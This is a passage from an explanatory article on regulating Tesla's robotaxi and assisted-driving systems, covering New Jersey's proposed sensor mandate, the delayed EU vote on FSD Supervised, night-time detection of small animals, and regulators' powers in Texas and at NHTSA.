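Detecting degraded camera images has some overlap with seeing small animals at night. The cars use the same kind of cameras, and Musk cites photon counting as the answer to both glare and darkness. More importantly, software could use the light level to estimate how far away it could detect a low-contrast animal, then slow the car until it could stop within that distance. NHTSA has not asked Tesla to extend degradation detection in this way, from recognising bad images to recognising the limits of normal ones.

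### The New Jersey sensor bill

A New Jersey bill, *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026), would set up a three-year pilot programme for fully autonomous vehicles. Each car would need a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities" that could detect and track obstacles if the cameras failed. Senators Andrew Zwicker and Gordon M. Johnson sponsor the bill, and Senator Diegnan co-sponsors it.

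The bill does not mention lidar or radar, although The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors* says it would require them in practice. Ultrasonic sensors are a doubtful substitute because they work only over a few metres, while a car at 35 mph needs about 28 metres to stop. The bill does not define what counts as the camera system, so thermal cameras might be treated as part of it or as a separate way of sensing.

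The additional sensors are meant to help the car avoid obstacles while it comes to a safe stop after a camera failure. Musk's kitten is a different case, because the cameras are working but do not detect it. A company could satisfy the wording with lidar and radar that took over only when the cameras failed, and its cars could still miss the kitten. But because these sensors are expensive, most companies would probably use them all the time, as Waymo does.

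Other clauses would also affect Tesla. Human drivers must be able to take control using, for example, a brake pedal, an accelerator or a steering wheel, all of which the Cybercab lacks. Driverless taxis could run only on "designated highways". No car in the pilot could enter a school zone, a construction zone or an area with many pedestrian collisions.

The bill would also let New Jersey's transportation commissioner prohibit driverless operation in extreme weather, power outages and "any other circumstances". Its definition of operating conditions includes time-of-day restrictions, so the state could stop a robotaxi service from running at night if the commissioner saw a reason to. The state would probably not learn from the bill's crash reports that the cars were hitting cats, because companies would have to report only crashes involving a death, a hospital visit, a deployed airbag or a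 pedestrian.

The Senate Transportation Committee advanced the bill on 11 May (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). In June, Asianet Newsable reported that the Senate bill and its Assembly counterpart, A3968, had cleared committees in both chambers and were awaiting the appropriations panels. The Verge expected a vote later in the year (*The robotaxi law that could ban Tesla*), and Popa still described it as a bill in October. The Next Web was premature in stating in July that New Jersey was "about to become" the first state with a sensor mandate.

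Electrek reports that Zwicker, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, proposed the bill after riding in a Waymo in Phoenix. He told The Verge that it was "not anti-Tesla". The argument for the bill is that if one kind of sensor fails, another that works differently can probably still guide the car to a stop. People can accept that argument without agreeing on whether cameras are good enough when they work.

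In *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, an appeal to its customers, Tesla objects that the bill would ban its technology instead of "prioritizing real safety outcomes and performance". Tesla wants a "technology-neutral" programme open to all qualified companies. It is right that the bill would exclude its current cars, but the bill does not name Tesla and would also exclude any other camera-only service.

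Waymo opposed an earlier version because it required a human tester in the driver's seat for all three years, according to New Jersey 101.5. Waymo said this would delay its service until at least 2028. The May text still requires human drivers at first, but allows a company to remove them after enough test miles. That change suits Waymo, whose cars already have the required kinds of sensor.

### Should the law specify equipment or performance?

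A performance rule would state what a car must do and leave the company to decide how. A company could comply by solving the problem with better cameras, but a poor system would not pass just because it had the right parts. Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes are good evidence that the right parts aren't enough, since cars with cameras, radar and lidar still drove into hazards. An equipment rule written around lidar could also stay in force long after thermal cameras, or something not yet invented, did the job better.

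An inspector can check in minutes whether a car has a radar, but it is hard to measure the car's performance before it is allowed on the road. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or one for about every 80 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse. At the Austin fleet's weekly mileage in mid-October, that would take 11 years.

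New Jersey's bill also includes a weak performance test. Before removing the human driver, a company must show that its cars have driven at least 50,000 miles on the state's roads without a major incident for which they were at fault. A perfect record over that distance would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of such incidents is below about one every 17,000 miles. Even if all the driving were at night and the cars met one cat per 1,000 miles, as in the earlier examples, they would meet only about 50 cats. Detecting all of them would show only that the miss rate is below about 6%, at the same confidence level.

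Staged tests like those suggested earlier for Tesla avoid most of this problem. A state could require a car to detect a kitten-sized dummy, under set lighting, from farther away than the car's stopping distance. A company could pass by using lidar or better cameras, or by driving more slowly. For the problem Musk described, this would be a better rule than a list of required sensors, and it would give Tesla the neutral treatment it has asked for. The test would not fully replace New Jersey's requirement, because a car that passes with its cameras working may have no backup when they fail.

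### The European vote that did not happen

The EU vote on FSD (Supervised) that Popa expected on 6 October did not take place. *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) had reported on 25 September that the committee would spend only 25 minutes continuing its discussion, and that December would be the first chance for a vote.

The EU's 27 member states would vote on Tesla's assisted-driving system in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. Approval requires at least 15 countries (55%) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the December meeting moved from the 1st to the 7th and then to the 15th. The draft agenda lists the item "with possible vote", so the committee could postpone the decision again.

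The process began in April 2026, when the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave the system provisional approval under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle regulation, an exemption for technology that does not fit the existing rules. By late November, twelve countries that together have about 28.7% of the EU's population had approved the system nationally, Faisal reports. France's transport minister said on 4 December that France would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

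If all twelve also vote yes, France brings the total to 13 countries and about 44% of the population. Adding Germany, the most populous member state, would raise that share to between 62% and 63%, just short of what is required. Tesla therefore needs at least two more countries, or several if Germany isn't one of them. A rejection would end the national approvals after six months, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

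The dispute has mainly been about speeding and whether drivers pay attention. Tesla agreed to tighten driver monitoring and to let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. It also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Jakobi adds that drivers must now hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and that in early December the European Commission still wanted technical changes to resolve safety concerns.

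### Did anyone ask about the dark?

The animals discussed in Europe were large ones. Nordic regulators questioned how the system would handle moose, according to Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*, and a Finnish official asked about hands-free driving on icy roads. Night performance does not appear among the main objections that reporters have described.

Tesla gave regulators some information about lighting. In *Article 39*, its online summary of the evidence for Europe, Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for time of day or lighting. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, which can distort the comparison between miles driven with and without it. Suppose crashes are three times as frequent per mile at night as by day, and 20% of the miles with the system on are at night, compared with 35% of the miles without it. The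 system would appear to cut the crash rate by 18% even if it had no effect by day or night.

A separate Tesla study on fixed routes in six European cities avoids part of this problem by giving results for day, night and twilight. Tesla describes such routes as structured validation and distinguishes them from observations of the whole fleet. City routes may also contain very few animals, so a good average at night would not show how well the system detects them.

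RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. It mentions busy traffic, many types of road and extreme weather, but not darkness. RDW may well have tested at night, and it says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information.

### Approval with a driver and approval without one

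Even a yes on 15 December would be weak evidence about Robotaxi, because RDW attributes the system's safety to "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver", which it concludes makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance. Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026) quotes RDW's statement that the system "is not self-driving". World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* reproduces an Estonian official's comment to Reuters that Estonia had approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility.

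The driver's contribution can be written as a product. If the software misses a share $m_s$ of hazards and the driver fails to catch a share $m_d$ of those, the share that neither catches is

$$m = m_s \times m_d.$$

If the software misses 2% of small animals and the driver misses one in 20 of those, together they miss only 0.1%. Without the driver, the rate is 2%, twenty times as high. A regulator that measures only the combined result cannot tell whether the software is good or the drivers are correcting its mistakes.

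RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. By the 3/n rule, such incidents probably happen less than once every 8 million kilometres. That is good evidence about Dutch drivers and the software together, but to assess the software alone, RDW would need to know how often drivers stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

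A supervising driver may help least with a grey kitten, which people also find hard to see in the dark. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that drivers become worse at supervising as a system appears more capable. Supervised cars could therefore have a very good record of avoiding other cars and pedestrians while both the software and the driver fail to see many kittens.

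### Who can limit a Robotaxi's hours in Texas?

Tesla decides when its robotaxi service in Austin closes, and the city cannot require it to close earlier because a 2017 Texas law bars cities from regulating driverless cars. Local votes like those Jackie Fielder proposed in San Francisco after KitKat's death would require a change in state law.

Under Senate Bill 2807, which Texas passed in 2025, a company needs authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to run a commercial service with nobody at the wheel. The company has to state, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the driving system fails. If the department finds that the cars endanger the public, it can suspend or revoke the authorisation or restrict how the company operates. It could presumably restrict driving at night, but repeatedly killing cats might not count as endangering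 the public.

NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect, but it does not set taxi timetables. A recall can lead a company to limit the conditions in which its cars operate, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off roads at risk of flooding. NHTSA could also treat a missed kitten as a sign that the software might miss a crawling child, which would be a much stronger reason to act than the animal's death.

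Two of NHTSA's other inquiries are more relevant to Robotaxi than the visibility investigation is. Potter reports that one concerns whether Tesla may legally deploy the Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals. The Texas Tribune reports that the other concerns Tesla's apparent failure to report crashes promptly. Late or missing reports would make the published count of animal collisions even less reliable.

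No Texas or federal rule appears to require a driverless car to detect small animals. The closest federal rule is NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking, which sets performance tests without prescribing sensors. Some of its tests with pedestrian dummies take place in the dark, so a night test for animals would not need a new kind of regulation. The existing tests use only vehicles and pedestrians as obstacles, so a car that never brakes for small animals could pass them all.
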